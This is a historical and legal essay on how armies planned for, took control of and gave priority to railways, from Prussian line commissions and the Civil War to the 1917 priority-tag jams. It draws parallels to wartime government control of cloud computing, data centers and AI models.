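For every line in the country, the planners first recorded the number of tracks, the gradients, the engines and wagons, the length of platforms and sidings, and the water supply for locomotives. They included lines that would never carry troops, because their wagons could be used on other lines. The Imperial Railway Office sent information each year, and the Section's own officers went out to fill the gaps. The Office had trouble getting documents even from the Prussian ministry, so the army had good reason to check for itself.

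The planners used this inventory to work out how many wagons each kind of unit needed, how long it took to board, how closely trains could follow one another, and how far apart trains from different places should arrive at the same station. They combined these results in the military timetable, which line commanders helped the General Staff and the railways revise every year.

A standard train made the calculation manageable. By 1914 it had 110 axles and could carry 600 tons, with up to 40 men or eight horses in each freight wagon. It averaged about 30 km an hour on main lines, which was slow even then, so a late train had a chance to make up time. Because the trains all ran at the same speed, they also had no need to overtake one another.

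On double track a train could leave every 20 minutes, or 72 a day, so an army corps that needed 140 trains took about two days to leave by one line. Single track allowed half as many trains a day, and the same corps took about four days.

The timetable covered more than moving troops to the frontier. The first trains carried reservists to their units, coal from the Ruhr and Upper Silesia to the naval ports, and valuable horses away from East Prussian stud farms that Russian cavalry might reach. The next group took complete units to their assembly areas. From 1912 the planners also included local trains for civilians and essential goods for the cities.

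Herman von Boyen, Prussia's war minister in 1841, worried that railway timetables would tie the state to a plan it could not change. On 1 August 1914 the emperor, Wilhelm II, briefly believed that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. His chief of staff, a nephew of the older Moltke, answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. After the war Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the railway department, published calculations that the railways could have taken four of the seven German armies east by mid-August.

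Staabs was defending his old department, and nobody can test his figures. But in 1913 the General Staff stopped preparing a separate plan for a large eastern deployment. The railways could have followed a second timetable if the staff had kept one up to date, and the lack of one is part of the reason the emperor had only one choice in August 1914.

### Officers who had to obey railwaymen

In 1870–71, on the French lines that Germany had captured, some commanders seized engines and carriages set aside for regular military services to move their own men. The army as a whole lost several trains for each one a commander gained, and the regular services sometimes stopped altogether. Herman Haupt, a Union railroad chief, had tried to stop the same practice in the American Civil War.

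In response, the German army's field regulations of 1908 required the officer in charge of a trainload of troops "to obey the instructions of the railway officials" and forbade any interference with the running of the railway. Even a general could not order a driver to leave early. At large stations, railway staff officers passed messages between the troops and the officials so that neither had to argue with the other.

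The rule worked because the army decided what had to move, where and in what order, while railwaymen decided how to move it. A stationmaster could not put a coal train ahead of an artillery regiment, but railwaymen, rather than the regiment's colonel, chose which siding to use. Near the front, specially trained railway troops ran the trains, and infantry officers had no more say there than at home.

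British railwaymen asked for the same division of labor. Pratt tells how a British war minister, some years before 1914, asked Sir Charles Owens, a railway manager, whether the railways could cope with an emergency. Owens staked his reputation that they could, provided that the army left the management to railwaymen. As a railway manager, he had an interest in that condition, but the German army had reached much the same conclusion after two wars.

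### Voluntary agreements

American law already provides for this kind of joint planning by officials and companies. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement in which competing companies share information and coordinate their work for national defense. Antitrust laws normally forbid competitors to coordinate in this way, but companies that act within an approved agreement have a defense if they are sued under those laws.

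On 11 June 2026 President Trump signed a memo that invoked the Defense Production Act to allow such agreements among munitions suppliers. Roque (2026), in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*, reports that the memo was meant to relieve bottlenecks in production capacity, supply chains and parts that take a long time to make. Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary of defense for industrial base policy, said he had pushed for the idea for nine months. He wanted to describe supply problems to the companies and let them "communicate and work together, essentially collude". The United States was then refilling weapons stocks it had used against Iran. The memo did not extend to AI.

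A voluntary agreement of this kind connects companies with one another as much as with the army. Line commissions did not need to connect the German railways with one another, because the railways already agreed on common standards through their own association. The munitions agreements are also meant to expand production over months or years, while line commissions tried to make good use of existing track and wagons for a few weeks. Finally, a munitions company can decline to take part, but Article 47 of the German constitution left railways no choice about carrying troops.

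Shipping is a closer match. Since 1997, American shipping companies have belonged to a voluntary agreement under the same act, in which they promise the military space on their vessels in an emergency. Military planners and company representatives work out routes and loads together beforehand, and the companies get preference for the Defense Department's peacetime cargo. Like a line commission, the agreement covers the use of existing transport and leaves the crews to run the ships. It also suggests that cloud providers could legally make a similar agreement without a new law.

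Such an agreement could be useful for computing, because a single cloud provider may not have enough spare chips in a crisis. To plan across several providers, officials would need to know how many chips each had, where they were and how busy they were. Providers guard those figures closely, and antitrust laws make sharing them risky. They might accept an agreement that protected them from lawsuits and let officials see the figures without showing them to competitors.

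### Evaluators inside AI companies

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, the bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

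These evaluators would share a workplace with the company's staff, as a line commission's officer shared his work with a railway official, but they would look for dangers in a model and help decide whether the company could release it. The officer wanted the railway to carry as much as possible, as soon as possible. The evaluators have more in common with the officials who inspected companies under Prussia's railway law of 1838. They would also report to a civilian regulator, and nothing in the proposal as Transformer describes it pairs them with a company engineer who shares responsibility for the result.

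Evaluators would still learn things that military planners want to know, such as which models are good at finding weaknesses in software. The government would have to decide whether evaluators could share this with the planners. If companies expected a safety inspection to lead to a military request, they would have a reason to show inspectors less. Prussia avoided this problem in part because the railway official on a line commission knew from the start that he was working for the army's plan.

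### A line commission for computing

Neither arrangement does what a line commission did. An equivalent for computing would pair a military planner with a senior engineer at each cloud provider and have them prepare a plan before any crisis. They would list the chips, power supplies and network links at each site. They would agree on standard packages of military software and test that each ran on the provider's machines, as the army had designed a standard train. They would decide which civilian work could stop, which could move to another region and which had to keep running. In an emergency, the planner would say which jobs mattered most, and the engineers would decide which machines ran them.

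The technical rule should transfer easily to AI computing. An officer who insists on a particular set of machines could disrupt thousands of other customers, much as a colonel who seized an engine could stop a line. Cloud engineers already spread work across machines, and no military staff could do it better from outside.

The timetable is harder to copy. The General Staff knew the size of its army, where it was going and roughly when the trains would have to run. But military demand for computing could rise at any point in a war, and an intelligence agency might need far more than planners had guessed. In the autumn of 1913 the German railway department began recalculating its timetable for trains running at 40 km an hour, and it had not finished by August 1914. The delay did little harm because trains could still run on the old schedule. AI companies replace models within months, so a plan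 written around one model could be useless after a year. Planners would do better to base plans on things that change slowly, such as buildings, power and network connections, and to test the software several times a year.

The railway official on a line commission could tell the army that a bridge was too weak for its guns, but he had no standing to object to the war. Cloud engineers would mostly be in the same position. An AI developer's staff, however, may want to discuss both whether a model will work and what the army intends to do with it. German regulations offer no precedent for the second discussion.

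## Taking over private railways in wartime: legal powers and compensation

Line commissions depended on companies that were willing, or at least obliged, to cooperate. Governments also wanted a legal right to direct private railways themselves if cooperation was not enough. From 1862, several countries passed laws that let the government take possession of railways in an emergency.

| Law | When it applied | Who could act | What the state could claim | Payment | End |
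|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, January 1862 | The president judged that public safety required it | President, through the War Department | Railroads and telegraph lines, with their equipment and staff | Damages assessed by commissioners | Suppression of the rebellion |
| Britain, August 1871 | An Order in Council declared an emergency | Secretary of State, by warrant | Any railway, or its rolling stock alone | "Full compensation" | One week, renewable |
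| Germany, June 1873 | The army mobilized | Military authorities | Transport, staff and rolling stock, and control of lines near the fighting | Official rates | The army's return to a peace footing |
| France, July 1877 | The army mobilized or assembled troops | War minister | All the staff and equipment the minister thought necessary | Official rates | No fixed date |
| United States, August 1916 | Time of war | President, through the secretary of war | Any system of transportation | No rule | No fixed date |

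### What the laws allowed

The American law of 1862 went furthest in its treatment of staff, making the officers and employees of any line the president took over part of the military establishment, subject to the Articles of War. In practice the War Department took only the lines it needed, 2,105 miles in all by Pratt's count. Many were in poor condition. On the railroad from Nashville to Chattanooga, the rails lay on rotten timbers that spread apart and let engines drop through. The army rebuilt some lines, changed the gauge of others, and pulled up the rails on more than 156 miles of track to use elsewhere. It returned each line when it no longer needed it, the last under an order of August 1865. An owner could therefore get back a line in better condition than before or one with its rails removed.

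In Britain, section 16 of the *Regulation of the Forces Act 1871* let the government take over private railways by warrant. Each warrant lasted only a week, so a minister had to keep renewing it. The minister could also take a company's engines and wagons without its line, which let the army collect rolling stock from areas where it did not need the track.

Germany and France relied more on services that each company owed the army. Germany's war-services law of 13 June 1873 (*Reichsgesetz über die Kriegsleistungen*) required companies to carry troops and stores and to lend staff and wagons. Companies in or near the theater of war also had to obey the army's orders about when to run or stop trains. If a company failed to do so, the army could do the work itself at the company's expense. The French law of 3 July 1877 gave the war minister a similar claim on railway companies' services. By 1914,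 according to Pratt, French companies could carry ordinary traffic on lines the army needed only to the extent the minister allowed.

France could also control railway workers through their military obligations. During a strike in 1910, the government called up the strikers and made them do railway work under military orders, so it did not need to take over any lines.

The American law of 1916 was one paragraph in an army spending act. Congress passed it during a dispute over the eight-hour day on the railroads, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*. The paragraph didn't include a rule on payment, but the Constitution requires just compensation whenever the government takes private property for public use.

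### Britain from 1914 to 1921

For about forty years, nobody in Britain decided who would run the railways if the government used its power to take them over. In 1892 Sir George Findlay, general manager of one of the largest companies, wrote about state control in wartime without mentioning the law that provided for it. Advisory bodies of officers and railwaymen drew up timetables and counted rolling stock, but they had no authority over the companies. In 1912 the government set up the Railway Executive Committee, made up of general managers, to prepare for state control and then exercise it.

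The government used the law on 4 August 1914. The president of the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for railways, was the Committee's official chairman, but Herbert Walker of the London and South Western Railway ran its meetings. The Committee passed military demands to the companies, which went on managing their own lines and giving their staff orders through the same channels as before. The encyclopedia Railway Wonders of the World describes the result as railways run "for the government but not by the government". The Board of Trade had no staff of its own for the job, as a minister admitted in Hansard (1920), the record of parliamentary debates.

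The government guaranteed the companies their 1913 net receipts, or income minus running costs. These totalled £47.4 million for all the controlled companies (Hansard (1921)). In return, the companies carried government traffic free of charge (Hansard (1936)). Under the guarantee, a company whose net receipts fell from £1 million in 1913 to £700,000 in 1917 would receive £300,000 from the Treasury. A manager could therefore send a wagon over a rival's shorter line without costing the shareholders anything, which a priority order could not have achieved as simply.

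Hansard (1920) records that the general managers of eleven companies negotiated the terms with the government, and each company then accepted them. These managers had a conflict of interest because they were now running the railways on the government's behalf. The terms were also hard to find. When a member of Parliament asked for the text of the agreement in April 1919, the government sent him press notices from 1914 and 1915 and said that later correspondence had modified the arrangements (Hansard (1919)).

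The guarantee was generous at first because 1913 had been a prosperous year. But it was a fixed sum of money, and British prices more than doubled between 1914 and 1920, so an unchanged dividend bought less than half as much by 1920. The Treasury bore the cost when wages and coal prices rose faster than fares.

An act of 1919 replaced the weekly warrants and extended possession to 15 August 1921. The companies still had claims for heavy wear on their track, among other things. Under the Railways Act of 1921, whose terms appear in the Irish Statute Book's *Composition of claims in respect of Government possession of railways*, the state settled these claims for £60 million, paid in two halves a year apart. The companies divided the money among themselves, or a tribunal did so if they could not agree. The government put the net cost of the railway agreements at £155–160 million, including lump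 sums (Hansard (1925)). This estimate credits the railways for government traffic at appropriate rates, so it covers the subsidy but not the ordinary cost of moving an army.

The owners got their railways back, but the 1921 act merged most of the network into four regional companies, as Tarran describes in a thesis on the legislation. Seven years of running the lines as one system had made it harder to justify returning to the old divisions.

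In the Second World War, the state made money from a similar arrangement. From 1941 it paid the railways a fixed £43 million a year, according to the Auckland Star's *Railway Guarantee* (1941), and kept anything they earned above that. By the end of 1944 it had collected £176 million (Hansard (1945)), so the railways had earned roughly twice what their owners received. Whether the state or the owners gained from such a guarantee depended on wartime traffic and the level of fares.

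### The United States from 1917 to 1920

American railroads tried to cooperate voluntarily in 1917, but laws against sharing traffic and revenue hindered them, and by winter freight had jammed the eastern lines. On 26 December President Wilson (1917) proclaimed that the government would take possession of the railroads two days later. The proclamation covered nearly every railroad in the country, along with the terminals, sleeping cars, grain elevators, warehouses and telegraph lines that formed part of their systems, but not city streetcars. In the statement *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems*, Wilson called the conflict "a war of resources no less than of men". He wanted transport under a single authority.

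That authority was William McAdoo, already secretary of the Treasury. Company officers kept running trains in their companies' names until he ordered otherwise, but he went further than the British Committee. He appointed regional and district directors from the companies' own managers and, according to Financial History (2024), told them to set aside their loyalty to those companies. He could also override state regulators and set freight rates.

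Parliament had promised compensation before Britain took any railways, whereas the American companies waited nearly three months after the takeover for a law on what they would receive. The Federal Control Act, passed in March (U.S. Congress, 1918), capped the yearly payment at a company's average operating income for the three years ending June 1917. A railroad that had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in those years could receive up to $10 million for each year of control. If it was paid the full amount and the line earned $15 million, the government kept the other $5 million. If the line earned $4 million, the government covered the $6 million shortfall. The president could agree to a different sum if undeveloped or abnormal conditions made the average plainly unfair.

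The government also had to return each line in substantially as good repair as it had found it, although it could charge the company for improvements. A company that rejected the government's compensation offer could receive up to 90 percent of the estimated amount and dispute the rest before a board of three referees, and then in the Court of Claims.

Officials expected compensation to the railroads to total about $945 million a year. Northern Pacific, one of the large western railroads, received $30,130,068.81 a year, a figure that Judge Williams cited in a later lawsuit. Congress provided $500 million, enough for little more than six months, because it expected freight charges to cover most of the cost.

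Small companies had more trouble getting compensation. The government took the Cimarron & Northwestern in December 1917 and handed it back in June 1918, but the two sides did not settle until 1923, according to Judge Littleton. The Marion & Rye Valley, a short line in Virginia, claimed compensation for a takeover that had not changed its daily operation. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1926 that the government owed the railway nothing, because it had taken nothing of value and caused no loss.

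The U.S. government did not go on to buy the railroads it had taken over. McAdoo asked Congress to extend federal control by five years, and the railway unions wanted the government to buy the lines. Congress refused both and returned the railroads to their owners on 1 March 1920, with their income guaranteed for another six months. The *Transportation Act of 1920* kept the 1916 power to take over railroads in wartime.

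### Whether federal control was wasteful

Most estimates put the Treasury's loss on the 26 months of federal control at somewhat more than $1.1 billion. The owners' compensation was $945 million a year, or about $2 billion for the whole period, so the railroads earned only about half of what the government had promised to pay for them.

Railroad executives and many in Congress blamed government management. The workforce had grown by about a tenth between 1917 and 1919. Late in the period of control, the government had signed national agreements with the unions. The companies complained that the work rules in these agreements made them pay for unnecessary labor.

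Walker Hines, who succeeded McAdoo in January 1919, blamed the loss mainly on rates that had not kept pace with costs. In 1918 the government raised wages from 1 January but did not raise freight rates until June, when it increased them by about a quarter. In 1919 it put off a further general increase for fear of feeding inflation. Hines had his own record to defend, but the regulator's later decision supports his explanation. Within six months of the lines' return to private control, it let managers raise freight rates by 25 to 40 percent, depending on the region, so private owners evidently could not run the railroads at the old rates either.

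The deficit is weak evidence of waste because much of it was a subsidy to shippers, who paid less than the service cost while taxpayers paid the difference. The complaint about work rules is stronger, because those rules outlasted federal control and private managers had to negotiate to remove them.

### The steel seizure of 1952

A president who takes over private property needs a law that allows it. On the night of 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills, hours before a strike was due to begin. Sawyer asked the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States, much as Britain had done with its railways. The government relied on the president's general powers as chief executive and commander in chief, not on any statute.

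On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue the seizure order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized it.

Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who argued that the president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. He put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had passed laws on taking over private industry that Truman had not followed.

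Truman's earlier seizure of the railroads was lawful. In August 1950 he took them over under the 1916 law to prevent a strike. The law required a "time of war," and although the United States had not declared war in Korea, this requirement could still be met because the Second World War had not formally ended. The army nominally ran the railroads until May 1952, so this seizure overlapped by several weeks with his unlawful seizure of the steel mills.

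Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, a commentary on public control of AI, cites the steel ruling to show that the Defense Production Act has limits. Congress let the act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, so a president who wanted to seize an AI company today would need authority from another law.

### The powers that survive

The 1916 law survives as section 2644 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Control of transportation systems in time of war*. The president now acts through the secretary of defense and may take all or part of "any system of transportation" and exclude other traffic from it as far as necessary. The section still has no rule on payment and no end date.

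Section 11124 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code also requires every railroad to use all the means it controls to speed the movement of troops and war material if the president demands priority for that traffic during war or threatened war. The section does not give the government the right to run the trains.

The broadest surviving powers concern communications and come from Section 606 of Title 47 of the U.S. Code. The president can close radio stations or put them under a government department after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. The president can take control of "any facility or station for wire communication", such as a telephone exchange, only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Wire control must end within six months after the war or threat ends, and Congress can end it sooner.

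Under a less familiar power in Title 16 of the U.S. Code, the president may take over federally licensed hydroelectric projects to make munitions "or for any other purpose involving the safety of the United States". The government could use this power to control some of a data center's electricity without taking over the data center itself.

### Whether any of them reaches a data center or a model

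The wartime power to take over transport systems almost certainly does not cover companies that rent out computers, because they do not carry people or goods. The one plausible exception is a computer center that runs a railroad's or airline's operations, since Wilson took telegraph lines and warehouses in 1917 as parts of the railroad systems they served.

Whether the wire power covers data centers is a closer question. The Communications Act defines wire communication broadly enough to include equipment and services incidental to sending signals by wire or cable, and every cloud data center contains such equipment. A government lawyer could argue that a data center is a facility for wire communication because its customers reach it over fiber-optic cable. The opposing argument is that most of the machines there compute rather than transmit signals. A chip training a model for a month sends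 no messages outside the building, and if a cable connection were enough, the law would cover almost every office in the country.

The history of these laws favors the narrower reading, because Congress legislated separately for other networks and did not treat the power over railroads as covering them. Fifteen months after the United States entered the First World War, Congress passed a resolution on telegraph, telephone, cable and radio systems, which a White House (1918) proclamation quotes. Six months before Pearl Harbor, the Justice Department (1941) advised that the president could already take over radio stations. Telephone lines needed a new law, and in January 1942 Congress gave the president what the committee report *Powers of President* called substantially the same power over wire facilities. Congress acted seven weeks after Pearl Harbor, so it might pass a similar law for data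 centers quickly if a president wanted one.

In 1951 Congress extended the government's emergency power over radio to devices that emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilocycles and 100,000 megacycles and could serve as a navigational aid more than five miles away. Congress wanted to keep enemy aircraft from homing in on American transmitters. Data center processors run well inside that frequency range, but the extension doesn't cover servers because they are no use as navigational aids at that distance.

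No court has decided whether section 606 covers data centers. In the 2010s lawyers disagreed over whether it would let a president shut down parts of the internet, and in 2020 senators from both parties introduced a bill to narrow it. The legal debate about compelling AI companies has focused on the Defense Production Act. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, even that act's core powers, designed for steel mills and tank factories, are an awkward fit for a dispute over AI safeguards.

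Using any of these laws to take control of an AI model would be even harder. They let the government control stations, facilities and their equipment, and a trained model is none of these. If the government took control of a data center where a model was stored, it would not clearly gain the right to copy or change the model. The surviving laws also lack the 1862 provision that put a company's staff under military discipline, so the government could not count on the help of the engineers who know how to run the model.

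### What the owner of seized computers would receive

The government must pay even when its control is temporary. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, argues that Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take half of the largest AI companies' stock would be a taking of property because it would give the government control. It cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that New York had taken property by making a landlord accept a cable box on the roof. That case concerned a permanent installation. A closer precedent for temporary control is a 1951 ruling on a coal mine that the government took over during the Second World War to avert a strike. The owner kept title and the mine kept working, but the Court still required the government to cover operating losses caused by its own orders.

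The railway formulas would undercompensate a fast-growing business. Suppose a cloud provider's data centers earned $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion in the three years before a takeover, and would have earned $8 billion in the next. The American rule of 1918 would pay the three-year average, about $2.3 billion, or 29 percent of the lost earnings. The British rule would pay the last year's earnings, $4 billion, or half. Neither rule would pay anything for a new data center with no earnings. The 1918 act's exception for undeveloped conditions would probably become the main subject of dispute.

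Courts might prefer the market price, since companies rent out chips by the hour, whereas railways had no comparable price for a whole line. But a military emergency could push up the rental price of chips. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that when the government took a tugboat, it did not have to pay the part of the boat's value that government wartime demand had created. With chips, it would be difficult to separate that part from the value created by ordinary growth in demand for AI. The hydroelectric law avoids the problem by basing payment on "a reasonable profit in time of peace".

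Getting the property back in good repair would also protect an owner of AI chips less than it protected a railway's owner. If $10 billion of chips have a useful life of five years, they lose about $2 billion of value a year. After a 26-month takeover, as long as the American one, the owner would get back working machines that had lost about $4.3 billion of value. Wilson's proclamation promised railroad owners an income above depreciation, and a cloud provider would need the same promise to avoid a loss.

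Customers who moved their data to another provider during a government takeover of a cloud company might well stay there, whereas most railway passengers had no other line to use. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the company could no longer serve its customers. In 1949 the Supreme Court ruled that the owner could claim for the lost value of its delivery routes as well as rent for the building. A cloud provider could make the same argument on a far larger scale.

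If the government copied a model, the developer would keep the original but lose the license fee and perhaps some of the value of keeping the model secret. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property that the government must pay for if it takes them. Federal law lets the government use a patented invention without permission, and the owner can then sue for reasonable compensation. This patent rule may be the closest guide to how a court would price a copied model.

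The timing of payment could matter as much as the amount. Under section 606, an owner who rejects the president's figure receives 75 percent of it and has to sue for more. If the figure were $4 billion a year, the owner would get $3 billion a year during the case, and a company that owed its lenders $3.5 billion a year would run short of cash long before a judgment. In 1918 Congress dealt with this problem by letting the president buy the railroads' bonds and notes out of the $500 million fund, but section 606 has no similar provision.

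## What happened when military traffic had priority

Because taking over a railway was a large step, armies more often claimed only priority for their own trains. The troops usually arrived on time, but loaded supply wagons often stood for days or weeks near the stations where the army needed them, because priority sped up the journey and not the unloading.

### Wagons and turn-round time

A railway can load only the wagons that have come back from their last trip. Planners therefore work with turn-round time, the number of days between one loading of a wagon and the next. It covers loading, the journey out, unloading and the journey back. The relation is:

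wagons needed = wagons loaded each day × turn-round time in days

Suppose an arsenal loads 100 wagons a day for an army. Loading takes one day, the journey three, unloading one and the return three, so the turn-round time is eight days and the job needs 800 wagons. If the station near the army has too few men to unload, and each wagon waits there for eight extra days, the turn-round time doubles to 16 days. The same 800 wagons can then carry only 50 loads a day, half as many as before, even though no engine has broken down and every train has run on time.

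Giving military trains priority does little to shorten their turn-round time. If priority cut the journey out from three days to two, the turn-round time would fall from 16 days to 15, and daily loadings would rise from 50 to 53. Other trains would take longer to turn round because they would have to wait in sidings while military trains passed.

Military freight uses wagons less efficiently than ordinary trade. *Rolling Stock*, a lesson from a US Army course on railway planning, notes that it mostly runs one way, from a port or depot toward the front, so few wagons carry freight on the way back. Planners in the course add a 10 percent reserve, which raises the total from 495 boxcars to 545 in the worked example in *Determining Turnaround Time*. For the arsenal, a reserve that size would cover a delay of less than one day.

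### Haupt and the generals

In 1862 Herman Haupt was in charge of railroad construction and transport for the Union army in northern Virginia. General John Pope, who took command there on 26 June, thought the army's supply officers could run the trains and gave Haupt nothing to do, so Haupt went home. Ten days later the War Department telegraphed him: "Come back immediately. Cannot get on without you. Not a wheel moving." Pope was only partly at fault, because Confederate raids had also damaged the lines. Haupt soon had trains running again, and Pope left him alone after that.

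Another general, Samuel Sturgis, wanted trains to take 10,000 men 18 miles, about a day's march. Haupt was short of cars and expected more urgent requests, so he delayed. Sturgis sent a guard to arrest him and took over the railroad himself, until the commander-in-chief threatened to arrest Sturgis. Haupt then found the cars. They were ready early the next morning but still empty at two in the afternoon, and they blocked all other traffic until Haupt removed them. According to Pratt, the affair disrupted the line for 24 hours and kept 10,000 men out of a battle they could have reached on foot.

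Most of the trouble had pettier causes. One officer's wife stopped a supply train while she looked for lodgings in a nearby town, delaying it and three trains behind it by three hours each. An army paymaster set up his office in a boxcar on a main line and would not leave until soldiers carried out his furniture. Doctors held hospital trains past their departure time to collect more wounded. Supply officers sent the front far more than it could use, and on one day the Orange and Alexandria Railroad brought back 142 cars that nobody had unloaded. These people had military reasons or military rank, and priority gave them no reason to consider other trains.

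Haupt wrote that a single-track railroad in good order could supply 200,000 men if the army unloaded cars at once and trains kept to their schedule, but would not supply 30,000 otherwise. If turn-round time explained this whole 6.7-fold difference, a three-day round trip would have had to become a 20-day one. Waiting cars also filled the sidings where trons on a single track had to pass each other, a harm that the formula leaves out.

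The man who made these estimates was arguing for his own authority, and nobody tested the figure of 200,000. But the Union supplied more than 100,000 of Sherman's men over one railroad in 1864, so the figure is not absurd.

On 10 November 1862 the secretary of war ordered commanders along the military railroads to keep working parties ready, day and night, large enough to unload a whole train at once. The order also barred officers of any rank from interfering with the running of the cars. The penalty for breaking either rule was dismissal from the army. Daniel McCallum, who ran the Union's military railroads, later called the order "the very foundation of success".

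The order did not work everywhere. In July 1863, days after the battle of Gettysburg, Haupt found the line there blocked by cars that nobody had unloaded, while wounded men lay for hours waiting for a train. The order made commanders responsible for unloading, but it could not guarantee that a small town suddenly supplying an army had enough workers and platforms.

### The Prussian supply jams of 1866 and 1870

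Prussia's planners had the line commissions and, by 1870, a detailed timetable for moving regiments to the frontier. The rules for supplies were much looser. In 1866 contractors and depot officers cared only about sending goods off, and the railway companies had to accept whatever they were given. At the other end, railway staff said that unloading was not their job. Long trains of emptied wagons stood near the front instead of going back for another load.

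Four years later the same thing happened on a larger scale. As soon as the troops reached the French frontier, depots sent so many provisions after them that the lines along the left bank of the Rhine jammed as far back as Cologne and Frankfurt. On 11 August 1870 the army ordered that supplies move only on the express instruction of its chief supply officer or an inspector-general of communications. On 5 September, 2,322 loaded wagons were still standing on five lines, holding 16,830 tons of provisions for the Second Army, enough for 26 days.

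Supplying the Second Army with food was a small transport task. It ate about 650 tons a day, which filled about 90 wagons at the average load of 7.25 tons, so two or three trains a day would have fed it. The railways had already brought almost a month's food most of the way, yet many German soldiers went hungry and some of the food spoiled in closed wagons.

The trains arrived at stations that had too few sidings and laborers, and the army was losing the horse-drawn vehicles meant to carry food onward. The First Army began the war with 2,000 of these vehicles, and by 17 October its inspector-general had 20 left, partly because the army had taken them to carry ammunition. The Germans would have fared worse had they not captured French stores at Metz and other towns. According to Pratt, supply did not become even roughly regular until the end of 1870, after the army had set up more depots where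 it could hold goods back.

French officers had used wagons as warehouses even more freely. Metz had four miles of sidings, according to Weapons and Warfare, but they still filled with supply wagons that nobody could identify or reach. The Germans captured about 16,000 French wagons at Metz and elsewhere, many of them loaded.

Both armies were better at moving men than stores. Better planning explains part of this on the German side, but soldiers are also easier to move by rail because they can get off the train themselves, while stores such as flour have to be unloaded.

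### Germany's winter of 1916–17

By the First World War, the German states owned nearly all of the country's railways, and the army had spent decades preparing to use them, so failures could no longer be blamed on quarrels between railway companies. The railways handled the mobilization of 1914 well and supplied both the fronts and industry for two years, but they nearly broke down in the winter of 1916–17.

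In the late summer of 1916 the German army's new leaders, Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff, demanded that industry roughly double its output of ammunition and triple that of artillery and machine guns by the following spring. The plan, known as the Hindenburg Program, first required bricks, cement, steel and machinery for new factories. That autumn the railways had to carry these materials as well as troops and supplies for a campaign against Romania and the potato and sugar-beet harvest.

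German armies now stood from northern France to the Balkans, so a wagon sent to them was away for longer. Worn-out engines waited for repair because skilled mechanics were in the army or the arms factories. Then the rivers and canals froze, and coal that normally went by barge needed wagons too. Wagons were taking longer to return for their next load just as the army asked for more loadings.

Coal was the worst loss. It piled up at the Ruhr mines because there were too few wagons to move it, while factories, power stations and the railways themselves ran short. Locomotives burned coal, so each missed delivery made the next one harder. Even arms plants with official priority had to stop work, and steel output in February 1917 was lower than six months earlier, before the program began. The government appointed a commissioner that month to decide who got coal, and the army had to suspend work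 on many of its half-built factories.

The shortage left civilians cold and hungry. Railways cut passenger trains, and cities closed schools and theaters to save fuel. The 1916 potato harvest had been about half the previous year's, and in many towns people ate turnips (strictly swedes) through what Germans still call the turnip winter. Official rations in some cities fell below half of what a working adult needs. The available food arrived late, and some potatoes froze on the way.

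It is hard to say how much of this came from military priority. The British blockade had cut off imported food and fertilizer, bad weather had ruined the potatoes, and farmers sold a good deal outside the rationing system. Even with no army to supply, the railways would have delivered too little. But the army's demands did put coal and food behind military traffic, and the coal shortage hurt the army's own program as much as anyone else. State ownership and half a century of military planning did not prevent the shortage, because the network could not carry everything demanded of it, whatever the order.

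### The priority tags of 1917

The United States could copy a system that had worked in June 1916, when it mobilized the National Guard on the Mexican border. Officials had put placards on cars carrying government property so that railroads would move them first. The placards marked only a small part of the traffic, and Dixon (1922), in *Railroads and Government*, an account of federal railroad policy, credits them with preventing congestion.

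In 1917 almost any government official, however junior, could obtain priority tags, and at times more than 80 percent of rail freight carried them. Railway Age's *The Great Railroad War*, a review of a 2017 book by the historian Rudolph Daniels, puts the share as high as 85 percent in some regions.

Suppose a line can run 100 trains a day and shippers want to run 130. If 20 of them have priority, all 20 run and the delay falls on the rest. If 80 percent have priority, there are 104 priority trains, more than the line can carry. Some priority trains must then wait for others, and the 26 ordinary trains, which may include those carrying coal for the locomotives, do not run at all.

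Contracts made matters worse. According to Roads to the Great War (2024), the government paid manufacturers once their goods were on a train, so they sent goods off as soon as they had made them, whether or not a ship was waiting. Some private traders also left goods in cars at the ports until prices rose.

Congress passed a priority law in August 1917, and the president put Robert Lovett, a railroad executive, in charge of priorities. By mid-November Lovett had issued only two orders, one for coal going to the Great Lakes and one reserving open-topped cars for certain goods. Meanwhile, the number of tags kept growing without his involvement.

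Even a single well-meant order could move a shortage from one place to another. *The Wilsonians As War Managers* (Johnson, 1977) describes how the coal order relieved the upper Midwest but left Ohio short while coal trains passed through the state. Some Ohioans tore up track to stop the trains, and one mayor seized a coal train. In December a much broader order put many goods ahead of coal. That month Harry Garfield, the federal fuel administrator, complained to Lovett that thousands of loaded cars were standing on the tracks "while coal-bins are empty".

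Sources count the stranded freight differently. *Railroad Adminstration Survey Report* (1918), a press notice from the agency that ran the lines after the federal takeover, found 44,320 carloads of export freight, about 2 million tons, waiting at six Atlantic ports in December 1917. Of these, 12,552 were still in cars. Railroad crews had dumped 23,419 on the ground, some of them in desperation to free the cars, and the rest filled piers and warehouses. *Financial History* gives more than 180,000 loaded cars at East Coast ports in early November, which probably includes domestic freight. It adds that shippers who feared a car shortage made one certain by hoarding empty cars.

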